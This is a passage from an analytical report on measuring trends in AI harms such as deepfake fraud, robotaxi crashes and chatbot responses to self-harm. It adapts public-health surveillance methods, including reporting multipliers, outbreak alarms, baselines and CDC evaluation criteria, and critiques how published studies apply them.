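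Reporting rates can also rise as a disease becomes established. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* estimates that the typical state detected about 13% of infections in the spring of 2020. By that fall, the national detection rate was between 24% and 35%. Using the spring rate to estimate the fall's infections from reported cases would have produced a number that was much too high.

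A multiplier can also change because researchers have improved their method. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 39 salmonella illnesses for each laboratory-confirmed case, up from 29 in estimates published in 2011. The earlier work used bloody diarrhea as the main predictor of whether a sick person would see a doctor and give a sample. The new work uses a survey of the public to account for fever, age and other factors as well. Estimated foodborne illnesses from another bacterium, campylobacter, rose from 845,000 to 1.87 million a year, but better tests and the new method may explain much of the rise. Measuring the trend would require recalculating the old estimate with the new method.

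Multipliers from one country may be useless in another. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* cites an average of 58 salmonella cases per reported case in the European Union, but 2,080 in Portugal. These estimates are very uncertain, but the gap is a good reason not to apply an American multiplier to AI complaints in India.

Mengesha and colleagues used a multiplier to estimate the number of victims of a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about it in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Since about one fraud victim in 20 complains to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, the team estimated around 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. Nobody knows how many of these frauds involved a deepfake.

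The team applied the same complaint rate to both years, so the estimated number of victims grows as fast as the number of complaints. A fixed multiplier gives a better idea of how large the problem is, but it doesn't correct any error in the trend.

### Asking the public

Surveys can find cases that never reached any official system. For *Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests* (2024), Santillana, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 306,799 American adults in 17 rounds between June 2020 and January 2023. They asked about positive COVID tests and when people had been sick. Participants came from online panels rather than a random sample, so the team weighted the answers to match the census.

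Until January 2022, the survey and the official counts rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.96. The government then distributed home tests on a massive scale, with no central system to record the results, and the correlation dropped to 0.55. For the next 11 months, the survey implied about 79 million confirmed infections, while official counts showed 25 million, about a third as many.

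When two signals diverge, either could be wrong. Santillana and colleagues compared both with a third, the amount of virus in wastewater, which doesn't depend on anyone taking a test. Its correlation with the survey barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.89, but its correlation with official counts fell from 0.79 to 0.31. This is strong evidence that the official counts had drifted.

A similar survey for AI could ask a new sample of people each year whether someone had imitated a relative's voice to demand money from them, whether they paid, and whom they told. The last answer would give the reporting rate directly. Asking what happened would be better than asking about "AI fraud," because people's ability to recognize AI changes over time. Some victims would still not realize they had been deceived.

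Surveys become more precise as a harm becomes more common. A survey of 10,000 people would find about 200 victims of a harm that affects 2% of them, but only one victim of a harm that affects 0.01%. Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys for harms that are already widespread, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, and for harms too private for anyone to report. But shame can affect surveys too, and *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* warns that they seriously undercount rare, stigmatized groups.

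Mistaken answers can also distort survey estimates of rare harms. If 0.5% of respondents wrongly report a harm, a survey of 10,000 people will include about 50 false cases, enough to outnumber the real ones for most serious AI harms.

### Choosing what to divide by

The right measure of exposure depends on the harm. Miles driven is a good measure for vehicle crashes, as is the number of conversations for bad chatbot responses. The number of users is easier to obtain, but it doesn't reflect changes in how much each person uses a service.

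Exposure can be hard to measure even when the unit is miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes of self-driving vehicles in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. To estimate the 2025 mileage, they took milestones that Waymo had announced and scaled them up by Waymo's share of the industry. That share was 49% by miles and 68% by crash reports, and they used the average. The 2025 rate would be about 7.5 using 68% and about 4.4 using 49%.

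The crash count may also be too low, because the calculation doesn't adjust for the higher reporting threshold that took effect in June 2025. If the change removed a quarter of the second half's crashes from the count, and the two halves of the year would otherwise have had equal numbers, the estimate rises from 5.5 to 6.2. Using the lower mileage estimate as well raises it to 8.5. The crash rate probably fell, but by an uncertain amount.

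A convenient measure of exposure can miss most of the growth in use. Mengesha and colleagues measured exposure to wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition as the share of US jurisdictions whose police have the technology. They estimated that this share rose only from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, police searches on one commercial system doubled. If wrongful arrests had also doubled, dividing them by jurisdictions would make the technology look far more dangerous, even though the number of wrongful arrests per search might not have changed.

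For AI agents, the natural measure of exposure would be the number of tasks they carry out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of agent failures, draws on public disclosures and has no count of tasks. It states that none of its counts estimate how common failures are. Companies seldom report cases where safeguards worked, so the catalog also can't show what share of dangerous situations ended in harm.

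Exposure is even harder to estimate for deliberate misuse, because it is the number of attempted attacks, and attackers don't publish how many they make. Targets may never notice a failed attempt, and those who do have little reason to report it. Suppose scammers make 1 million attempts one year and defraud 1,000 people, then make 10 million the next year and defraud 2,000. The success rate has fallen by 80%, perhaps because people have become more careful. Someone who sees only the number of victims can't distinguish this from a year when scammers made 2 million attempts and succeeded at the same rate as before.

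Analysts can divide the number of victims by the number of people scammers could reach. This gives the average person's risk of becoming a victim, which is useful for planning support services. But about 96% of American adults use the internet, a share that has been stable since 2023, so the denominator hardly changes and the rate follows the number of victims. A survey that asked how many suspicious calls people had received would give at least a rough count of the people targeted.

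### The monitoring-question method

Mengesha and colleagues combine estimates of harm and exposure in a procedure for comparing two periods. An analyst first writes a four-part *monitoring question* to fix what to count before anyone looks at the numbers.

| Part | What it defines | Example for chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
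| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in each period from the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. Tier 2 is an estimate that combines partial sources, such as user numbers and web traffic. Tier 3 is a range estimated by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst moves to Tier 4 and makes no estimate. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates determines confidence in the result.

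The directions of the two trends give one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

*Escalating* cases need an urgent response, and *Concentrating* cases need measures aimed at the people still exposed. In *Mitigating* cases, safeguards may be working but need watching. *Receding* cases may need no new action. The labels don't measure the size of the harm, which can keep growing even in a *Mitigating* case.

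Three of the paper's five detailed cases end without a classification. One concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded data breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's records didn't give the size of the firm, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed. Leaving the case unclassified was reasonable, because an analyst could have used the same source to argue for either a rise or a fall.

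### Testing the self-harm case

For chatbots and self-harm, the team scaled up ChatGPT's weekly users to include other chatbots, using each company's share of web traffic. With about 18% of ChatGPT's users in the United States, this gave an estimated 34 million American chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The team then applied OpenAI's figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning, 0.15% of weekly users, to every week, which gave an estimated 4 million at-risk conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

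To estimate how many went wrong, the team used OpenAI's test scores for successive ChatGPT models:

| Period | Assumed share of undesired responses |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | 60% |
| August to September 2025 | 20% |
| October to December 2025 | 8% |

The harm rate for 2024 is 60% because the team assumed 60% for every month. The 33% rate for 2025 is an average of the three shares, weighted by the growing number of conversations. These rates give 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The drop in the harm rate comes from OpenAI's test results, so it isn't independent evidence that real conversations improved.

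OpenAI designed those tests to be difficult, so ordinary conversations probably went wrong less than 60% of the time. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million may therefore be much too high. The improvement could still be real, since OpenAI also reported fewer bad responses in actual use.

Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much as ChatGPT. If they accounted for about a third of use in 2025 and their harm rate stayed at 60%, the overall rate would have been 42% instead of 33%, with about 5 million harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal improvement matters more as ChatGPT's share of users shrinks. They also note that many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are drawn to companion chatbots designed to agree with them. The harm rate could have risen on those services while the average fell.

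OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and nobody outside the company knows the figure for 2024. The 2024 figure affects the estimated totals, though not the harm rate, where it cancels out. If the figure was 0.10% in 2024, harmful conversations rose 2.5-fold, from 1.6 million to 4 million. If it was 0.25%, they didn't rise at all. A survey cited in the paper found that the share of American adults using chatbots for health information doubled in a year. But by the team's estimate, the number of users grew even faster, so it isn't clear whether the share of users in distress rose or fell.

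The team also simulated the uncertainty. They used an uncertainty factor of 2 for the harm estimates, meaning a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate, and a factor of 1.5 for exposure. Exposure almost always rises in the simulations. The harm rate falls by more than about 5% in around 82% of cases and rises by more than that in around 14%.

The method then subtracts the second share from the first and treats the difference, 68%, as the probability that the case can be classified. Splitting that 68% in proportion to the two shares gives the published results of 58.6% for *Mitigating* and 9.8% for *Escalating*, leaving 31.6% unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, lower than the simulated probability that the harm rate fell.

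Neither percentage describes the main uncertainty well, which is whether OpenAI's tests reflect ordinary conversations at every company. The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, but the team had calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the test scores, so an error in the number of users would affect both equally and cancel out of the rate. The team also chose its uncertainty factors by rough judgment.

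### When biases don't cancel

Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out. For an estimate that relies on reports, this requires a constant reporting rate:

estimated growth in harm = true growth × (later reporting rate / earlier reporting rate)

If people stop reporting a harm as it becomes familiar, the last term falls below 1 and the estimated growth is too low.

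The self-harm figures can show how far the reporting rate would have to drift to reverse a result. The harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, a relative drop of 44%. If an analyst had found the same drop using reports, and the reporting rate had also fallen by 44%, the true harm rate wouldn't have changed. If reporting had fallen further, the true harm rate would have risen, and the correct label would be *Escalating* instead of *Mitigating*.

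Reporting rates in public health have fallen further than that. When the swine flu multiplier rose from 33 to 84, the reporting rate dropped by 61%. With a drop that large, an apparent 44% improvement would actually be an increase of about 41%. Official COVID counts at first closely matched the survey, but later included only about a third of its cases. Reporting fell in both cases because testing changed once cases were common, not because people lost interest, but the effect on a trend is the same.

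Widening the uncertainty factor would make the method abstain more often, but it wouldn't correct the central estimate. The simulation treats errors in either direction as equally likely, whereas fading reports always push the estimate down.

The team also notes that for many harms, the available data don't allow a comparison between two periods. It adds that the method compares only totals for whole periods, so a harm that surged in the spring and vanished by the fall could look like a steady increase.

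Reporting rates sometimes stay level, as they did for fraud complaints and for diseases in North Carolina, but an analyst can't know this from a single measurement. German and colleagues suggest that evaluators may need to measure a system's sensitivity in each of several years. For AI fraud, that could mean repeating a victim survey and recalculating the multiplier every year. Small changes would still be hard to detect. Even for swine flu, the estimated ranges for the two multipliers, 23 to 49 and 50 to 163, nearly overlap.

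## Detecting change when a harm has a steady background level

A yearly survey can show how a reporting rate is changing, but anyone following a signal monthly must also decide which rises deserve attention. Health agencies have used software for this since at least the early 1990s, because common diseases never drop to zero and nobody can investigate every case. Their methods are good at catching sudden outbreaks but much worse at catching a slow rise, which may be how many routine harms grow.

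### How an outbreak alarm works

The software predicts the current count from past counts, sets a limit above the prediction to allow for chance, and flags the count if it is over the limit. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) describes a simple CDC version for use when there is little past data. This version averages the counts from the last seven days and sets the limit three standard deviations (a measure of how far counts typically stray from their average) above that average. If recent counts average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, the limit is 32.

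In theory, a limit that high should produce a false alarm about once in 740 days. But seven days of data give only a rough estimate of the average and standard deviation, so the real rate is closer to once in 65 days. Small counts raise the rate further. In an example where the past counts were all ones and twos, Allévius and Höhle calculated a false alarm nearly 10% of the time. Many AI harms have only one or two recorded incidents a month, so a simple alarm for one of them would often go off when nothing had changed.

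### The Farrington method

Since the early 1990s, England and Wales have used a more careful method named after the statistician Paddy Farrington. To judge a week, the original version uses the counts from the seven weeks around the same date in each of the previous five years. It fits a curve to those counts, allowing for steady growth or decline if the evidence for a trend is strong enough. It then sets a limit that the count should exceed in only about 0.5% of weeks without an outbreak.

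Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, give the formula that ranks the results:

exceedance score = (observed count − expected count) / (limit − expected count)

With an expected count of 20, a limit of 32 and an observed count of 38, the score is 18/12, or 1.5. Staff look into scores of 1 or more, starting with the highest. Ranking helps because the system checks more than 3,300 organisms every week, and if each had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, staff would get about 16 false alarms a week.

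A large past outbreak would raise the prediction and could hide the next one, so the method gives unusually high past weeks less weight. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, found that the original version did this to too many weeks. It reduced the weight of any week more than about one standard deviation above its expected count, which happens by chance in roughly one ordinary week in six. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) explains that reducing so many weights makes past counts look less variable than they were. The limit is then too low, and false alarms are too common.

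The revised method uses every week from the past five years, adjusts for the season and always includes a trend. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK Health Security Agency runs it. The method reduces a week's weight only if the count was more than 2.58 standard deviations above the expected count, which happens by chance about once in 200 weeks. The weight is then one divided by the square of that number of standard deviations, so a week five standard deviations above the expected count has 1/25 of the weight of an ordinary week.

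*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* found that the revised method had the highest sensitivity and specificity of the methods tested, though another method typically caught outbreaks two or three days sooner. Enki and colleagues found that the revised method outperformed the original on real counts of more than 2,000 organisms. They separated each series into a baseline and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward a year and recombined the two, so that they knew where every outbreak was.

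Neither result shows that the method can detect a slow rise. When Enki and colleagues separated the series, they treated any smooth trend as part of the baseline, so missing one didn't count against a method in their test. The Farrington method also treats a smooth trend as part of the baseline. If a count grows 2% every month, so does the fitted trend, and the predicted count rises with the actual one.

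Giving less weight to past outbreaks doesn't solve this either. It works for brief outbreaks, but if a count rises and stays high, high weeks eventually make up most of the baseline and the model treats them as normal.

### How a harm becomes its own baseline

A simpler alarm shows the problem in numbers. Suppose an analyst averages the last 12 months of reports about an AI harm and sets the limit two standard deviations above the average. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* describes a similar rule for malaria, though it compares each week with the same week in earlier years. If reports arrive independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so:

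limit = average + 2 × √average

Reports have been steady at 10 a month, which gives a limit of 16.3. They then jump to 40 and stay there.

| Month at the new level | Average of the previous 12 months | Limit | Alarm at 40 reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 16.3 | Yes |
| 5th | 20 | 28.9 | Yes |
| 8th | 27.5 | 38.0 | Yes |
| 9th | 30 | 41.0 | No |
| 13th | 40 | 52.6 | No |

The alarm goes off for eight months and then stops, though nothing has improved. After a year, the baseline is 40 reports, and it would take 53 to set off the alarm. If reports later fell to 20, the analyst would see a 50% improvement on the baseline, although the harm would still be twice as common as it was originally.

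Slow growth may never set off the alarm at all. Let y be the current month's count. If reports have been growing 2% a month, the average of the previous 12 months is about 0.881y. The alarm therefore goes off only if:

y > 0.881y + 2 × √(0.881y)

Subtracting 0.881y from both sides leaves 0.119y > 1.88√y, which is true only when y is above about 250. If reports start at 40 a month and grow 2% a month, they take 93 months to reach that level, so they could grow sixfold over nearly eight years without setting off the alarm. Forty a month is about the rate at which the AI Incident Database was adding incidents of every kind in early 2026. At 40 reports a month, growth has to exceed about 5% a month, or 80% a year, to set off the alarm.

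This calculation assumes that the counts grow smoothly. Real counts vary by chance, so about one month in eight would exceed the limit at first, compared with one in 30 if the harm weren't growing. But the next month's count would usually be back below the limit, so the analyst could easily dismiss each alarm as noise.

### Excess deaths in Britain

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has run into this problem in measuring *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what past data would predict. In February 2024 it introduced a method that predicts each month's deaths from a five-year baseline. The baseline ends a year before that month, so a new surge in deaths can't immediately raise the prediction. It also excludes months in which COVID-19 caused at least 15% of deaths.

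Later that year, ONS (2024) tested how much the length of the baseline mattered:

| Baseline | UK excess deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Old method, simple five-year average | 31,442 |
| New method, seven years | 14,880 |
| New method, six years | 15,417 |
| New method, five years (published figure) | 10,994 |
| New method, four years | −11,386 |
| New method, three years | −17,932 |

The number of deaths is the same in every row. Death rates were unusually low in 2019 and rose during the pandemic. A short baseline gives that rise more weight, so the model projects that it will continue, and deaths in 2023 look low by comparison.

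ONS acknowledged that, under its method, high mortality in one period raises the number of deaths expected in the next, so "gradually worsening population health will not be flagged as abnormal or problematic." ONS considered comparing deaths with the previous year's level instead of projecting the trend. A steady deterioration would then appear as an excess every year, but each figure would include only one year's worsening. ONS's *Excess deaths* (2025) still classed the estimates as in development.

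Statisticians sometimes include a harm in the baseline on purpose. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Excess mortality methodology* argues that COVID-19 deaths are now part of the normal background and that models of expected deaths should include them. This makes sense for spotting unexpected deaths, but excess deaths then no longer include the usual number of COVID-19 deaths, so anyone who wants to know how many people the disease still kills will need a different measure.

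### Three alarms instead of one

The trailing average fails because it only shows whether this month differs from the past year. A sudden jump might still mean that scammers have found a new technique, so an analyst should keep this *relative alarm* and add two others.

A *fixed reference period* shows how far the harm has risen since a chosen date. The analyst picks a period, such as the first year with good data, and compares every new count with it. If the reference average is 40, the limit stays at 52.6, and a count growing 2% a month crosses it in month 14 instead of month 93.

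Using a fixed reference still means treating the starting level as acceptable. If a harm was already severe in the reference year and hasn't changed since, neither alarm will go off. An *absolute limit* covers this case by setting the total amount of harm that should prompt action, regardless of past levels. The table uses a limit of 100 cases a month.

| Monthly cases | Relative alarm | Fixed reference | Absolute limit |
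|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from 10 to 40 and stay there | On for 8 months, then off | Stays on | Off |
| Grow 2% a month from 40 | Off until month 93 | On from month 14 | On from month 47 |
| Steady at 150 from the start | Off | Off | On from the start |

The relative alarm remains useful after the others have gone off. If a harm has been above its reference level for years, those other alarms are always on, so they can't show that something new happened last month.

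A fixed reference also lets an analyst add up small excesses with the *cumulative sum* method. Suppose the reference average is 40. Each month, the analyst subtracts 45 from the count and adds the result to a running sum, which is set to zero if it turns negative. An alarm goes off when the sum passes 25. If reports settle at 48 a month, they never reach the ordinary limit of 52.6, but the sum grows by 3 a month and passes 25 in the ninth month. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, found that a cumulative sum performed significantly better than three CDC alarms with short moving baselines. They applied it to the differences between observed counts and a model's predictions, so it would still miss a slow rise if the predictions rose too. *Using statistical methods and genotyping to detect tuberculosis outbreaks* describes a version in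 which the analyst has to specify the background rate.

British health officials combined some of these ideas during the pandemic. Simms and colleagues adapted the Farrington method to give daily COVID-19 alerts for 316 local areas, using a baseline of only 42 days. A rise soon becomes part of a baseline that short, but they also published each area's estimated growth rate. An area got a red rating if its cases exceeded the limit on at least two of the last 14 days, or exceeded the expected number on at least 12 of them. The second condition could catch a small but persistent excess. An area would meet it by chance only 0.65% of the time if its cases were equally likely to be above or below the expected number each day, independently of other days.

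Fixed references become outdated. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against going further back for baseline data, because data collection and reporting change over the years. If a new law doubles the reporting rate while harm stays constant, a comparison with an old reference year will show that harm has doubled. The analyst can measure the reporting rate again and correct for it, or choose a new reference year and state how much harm had grown since the old one.

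None of the three alarms will go off if the reporting rate falls as fast as the harm grows. The absolute limit in particular should apply to estimated harm instead of reports.

Dividing by exposure can also cause false alarms. Simms and colleagues originally adjusted for the number of COVID-19 tests. In March 2021 schools began testing pupils regularly, so the number of tests rose sharply and the share that came back positive fell. About a week later, testing dropped, the positive share rose and more areas turned red. The team then switched to using the number of cases alone.

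### Reports that haven't arrived yet

Recent months usually look better than they were because some reports have not arrived yet. An analyst can correct for this by dividing the number of reports received so far by the share that normally arrives by that point. If 80% normally arrive within a month, an analyst with 40 reports after a month would estimate an eventual total of 50. Forecasters call this *nowcasting*.

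The size of the correction depends on the harm. For robotaxi incidents, the average delay of 170 days is misleading, because the curve Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days. An incident enters the count with its first article, so a correction that includes coverage of lawsuits years later would overestimate how many incidents are missing.

Deepfake incidents are reported faster. Since 2021 the median reporting delay has been one day and the average 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents have been reported within four months. Abraham and colleagues corrected the last four months of their data, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. A fivefold correction implies that only a fifth of that month's incidents had been reported, which is hard to reconcile with a median delay of one day.

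Reporting delays can also change as a harm becomes familiar. Suppose journalists stop covering individual scams promptly and mention them later in general articles, so the share of reports that arrive within a month falls from 80% to 50%. If 40 reports have arrived after a month, the old correction still gives a total of 50, but the eventual total will be 80. The analyst would mistake slower reporting for a drop in scams.

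Simms and colleagues left the two most recent days off their graphs and marked the last four days of data as uncertain, instead of correcting for delays. For live monitoring, Abraham and colleagues suggest accepting that a harm has declined only after the decline has lasted a set number of months.

### Six phases of an AI harm

Alarms show only that something has changed. A government also needs to know what kind of problem it has, so Abraham and colleagues propose six phases, modeled on those that health agencies used during the pandemic. Unlike the four trajectories of Mengesha and colleagues, the phases describe the level of a harm as well as its direction.

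| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone undetected |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are scattered and very infrequent relative to use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and there are no effective controls yet |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents settle at a persistently high rate |
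| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls are working |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments only monitor harms in the first two phases, but investigate immediately if a harm is expanding rapidly or is endemic and unmitigated.

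Automatic rules assign each month a phase based on the recent trend and the month's adjusted level of incidents, measured in standard deviations from the average of the whole series. A level that isn't rising counts as rare and mitigated if it is low, endemic and mitigated if it is in the middle, and endemic and unmitigated if it is high. A clear rise counts as rapid expansion at any level. The rules also assign a low but rising level to rare occurrence, so some months fit two phases.

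Neither number measures whether anyone has mitigated the harm. If journalists lose interest and recorded incidents fall from high to low, the rules will change the harm's label from "unmitigated" to "mitigated" even if nobody has done anything about it.

A harm can also become part of its own baseline, because the rules compare each month with the average of the same series. A steady harm will, on average, fall in the middle band, "endemic and mitigated," whether it causes 5 incidents a month or 5,000.

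### The deepfake case

Abraham and colleagues tried the phases on robotaxis and deepfakes. For robotaxis, the phases in the AI Incident Database hardly matched those in California's collision data. For deepfakes, there is no official count to compare with. The deepfake study covers 296 incidents in the database from March 2017 to September 2025.

The team wanted to separate growth in harm from growth in attention and in the supply of tools. To measure attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake." For exposure, they used GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can mark projects they like with a star. They counted the stars of eight popular deepfake projects and halved the value of each star every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. A statistical model then predicted each month's incidents from searches, stars and time. The risk signal is the gap between the observed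 and predicted numbers:

risk signal = ln(observed incidents / predicted incidents)

An algorithm that detects shifts in level found a lasting rise in this signal in March 2022, about a year before raw counts surged. Over the remaining 43 months of data, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. The paper concludes that deepfakes went from dormant to endemic and unmitigated, with no recovery.

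Recorded incidents clearly increased, from about 0.3 a month before the break to 6.5 a month after it. The model still found a quiet period followed by a raised one when the team varied many of its settings. The date, cause and label of the change are much less certain.

The paper links the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But its list of the eight projects describes Roop as the tool behind a "2023 viral explosion," which came too late to explain a shift in March 2022. The list gives no date for FaceFusion.

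The estimated date of the break also varies between analyses. When the team tested how quickly stars should lose value, the break fell in February 2022 with a half-life of 6 or 12 months and in September 2021 with one of 24 months. The main analysis also used 24 months but placed the break in March 2022. When the team let the algorithm divide the series into more periods, the highest level began in January 2023, which fits Roop's popularity better.

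The raised level is an average over all 43 months. When the team grouped the months by level and trend, 13 fell into low-risk groups.

The label changes with the way the team divides the data:

| Analysis | Period | Incidents per month | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified set of three phases | March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | Endemic and unmitigated |
| All six phases | March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | Endemic and mitigated |
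| All six phases, shorter periods | January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | Endemic and unmitigated |
| All six phases, shorter periods | February to September 2025 | 13.2 | Rare and mitigated |

In the simplified set, anything more than 0.14 standard deviations above the mean that isn't an outbreak counts as endemic and unmitigated. With all six phases, the harm must reach 0.54 to count as unmitigated, so 0.43 falls short. In the last row, the busiest period in the data is classed as rare because stars had grown so much that the model predicted about that many incidents. Abraham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the risk had really returned to normal or the measure of exposure had grown faster than the incidents.

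GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure. Someone can star a project without using it, or make hundreds of fake videos without starring anything. Many scammers may use commercial services that aren't on GitHub. If stars grow faster than the use of deepfakes, the risk will appear to fall.

The model also uses time to predict incidents, with a curve that allows growth to accelerate. The prediction therefore includes some of the growth in deepfake harm, as it does with the Farrington trend. The signal shows how far incidents depart from that curve, so it can't show how much the risk has grown overall.

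The paper's signal for the quiet years before 2022 is based on very little data. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, most months had none, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the early signal depends on what the team substituted for zero. The small number of incidents also weakens the paper's most encouraging result, a large drop in risk after TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020. The team compared the three months before with the three months after, and at the usual rate those six months would have contained only one or two incidents.

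All the data come from public reports, mostly in the media. Adjusting for search volume helps only if searches for the word "deepfake" rise and fall with editors' willingness to cover another case. People may keep searching for deepfakes long after newspapers have stopped covering individual scams. Abraham and colleagues warn that no adjustment can fully separate growing risk from growing vigilance among the people who submit incidents.

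### Experts and their own baselines

Abraham and colleagues describe their own statistical methods, and any similar ones, as inadequate for determining risk. They propose that experts declare the phase after considering the model's results along with their own knowledge of the technology. For deepfakes, the six-phase rules gave "mitigated," but the team chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced deepfake risk in a lasting way.

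Public health works in much the same way. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues advise that a statistical deviation can trigger an investigation but isn't enough to define an outbreak. Confirming an outbreak takes judgment about its severity, the options for controlling it, the resources available and how concerned health officials are about outbreaks at the time.

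That last factor is a weakness when a harm has become routine. Experts who have seen deepfake scams every week for three years may have become less alarmed by them, and no formula would reveal the change. A panel could guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence would justify each phase. For "mitigated," it might require a named control and an independent measurement showing that harm fell after the control was introduced. It could also review the count for a fixed reference year at each meeting, so that members compare the harm with its original level as well as with last year's.

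## Evaluating signals and choosing a set to keep

Correcting a signal, auditing it and watching it for rises all cost money, so an agency has to decide which signals are worth keeping. The CDC guidelines by German and colleagues contain a procedure for this that was written for disease surveillance but needs little adapting for AI.

### The CDC's six tasks

Evaluators first consult the people who supply the data and the people who will act on it, because neither group will use the findings unless it accepts the standards behind them. For figures on AI fraud, these groups might include banks, police, victims' groups and AI companies.

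The second task is to describe the harm and the system that tracks it. Evaluators record how many people the harm affects, how severe and preventable it is, and the system's case definition, reporting route and running cost. German and colleagues include public interest among their measures of importance. A routine harm may score low on that measure even as it spreads, so evaluators should give more weight to the number of people harmed.

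Evaluators then decide what the evaluation is for and what the system must achieve to count as successful. They gather evidence, the fourth task, only after making these decisions. Fifth, they draw conclusions and recommend whether to keep the system or change it. Last, they share the lessons and make sure that people use the findings.

The evidence covers a system's usefulness and nine attributes. A system is useful if it helps people prevent or control harm, for example by showing that a problem they thought was unimportant does matter. The table applies the attributes to an imaginary complaint line for AI fraud.

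| Attribute | Meaning | What to check on the complaint line |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The system is easy to run | Steps between a complaint and a published count |
| Flexibility | It adapts to new needs at little cost | Time needed to add a question about a new scam |
| Data quality | Records are complete and valid | Share of forms that leave the product's name blank |
| Acceptability | People are willing to take part | Share of callers who finish the form |
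| Sensitivity | It detects a large share of real cases | Share of victims in a survey who complained |
| Predictive value positive | Recorded cases are real | Share of complaints that investigators confirm |
| Representativeness | It describes accurately who is harmed, where and when | Victims' ages and languages, compared with a survey |
| Timeliness | Each step is fast | Days from the scam to a public warning |
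| Stability | It works reliably and is there when needed | Days offline, and how long its funding lasts |

Stability in this sense means that the system keeps running, not that the reporting rate stays constant. A complaint website that never crashes is stable even if victims gradually stop using it. German and colleagues discuss whether the reporting rate stays constant under sensitivity, but anyone who wants to follow a trend should treat it as a separate, tenth attribute.

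### What improving one attribute costs

Raising sensitivity can lower predictive value positive. Suppose 1,000 victims of voice cloning file complaints. A strict rule that counts only complaints with a recording might find 200 real cases and 10 false ones, giving a sensitivity of 20% and a predictive value positive of 95%. A loose rule that counts every complaint mentioning AI might find 800 real cases and 700 false ones. Sensitivity rises to 80%, but predictive value positive drops to 53%, and investigators have 1,500 complaints to check instead of 210.

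Improving both at once usually makes a system more expensive and more complex, and the complexity can make it slower, less flexible and less attractive to the people who file reports. In 1983, health officials in Kentucky spent $4,299 asking for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. They found nine more cases than the ordinary system would have, and by treating those patients' contacts they prevented an estimated seven infections. That was probably worth the money, but the same effort would achieve little for a harm where reports don't help anyone prevent further cases.

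The right balance between speed and accuracy depends on what the signal is for. German and colleagues describe a system that typically learned of shigella cases 11 days after symptoms began, by which time the infection could have gone through two more rounds of transmission. A signal for a new scam technique may also need to be fast. For a harm that has been common for years, an accurate yearly figure is often more useful than a rough daily one.

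Officials also use signals to reassure people, which requires a higher standard. Buehler and colleagues write that for reassurance to be credible, negative results must be accurate and the system must have been shown to detect outbreaks of the size being ruled out. By that standard, an agency that says AI fraud hasn't doubled needs to show that its signal would have detected a doubling.

### How the CDC replaced COVID-19 case counts

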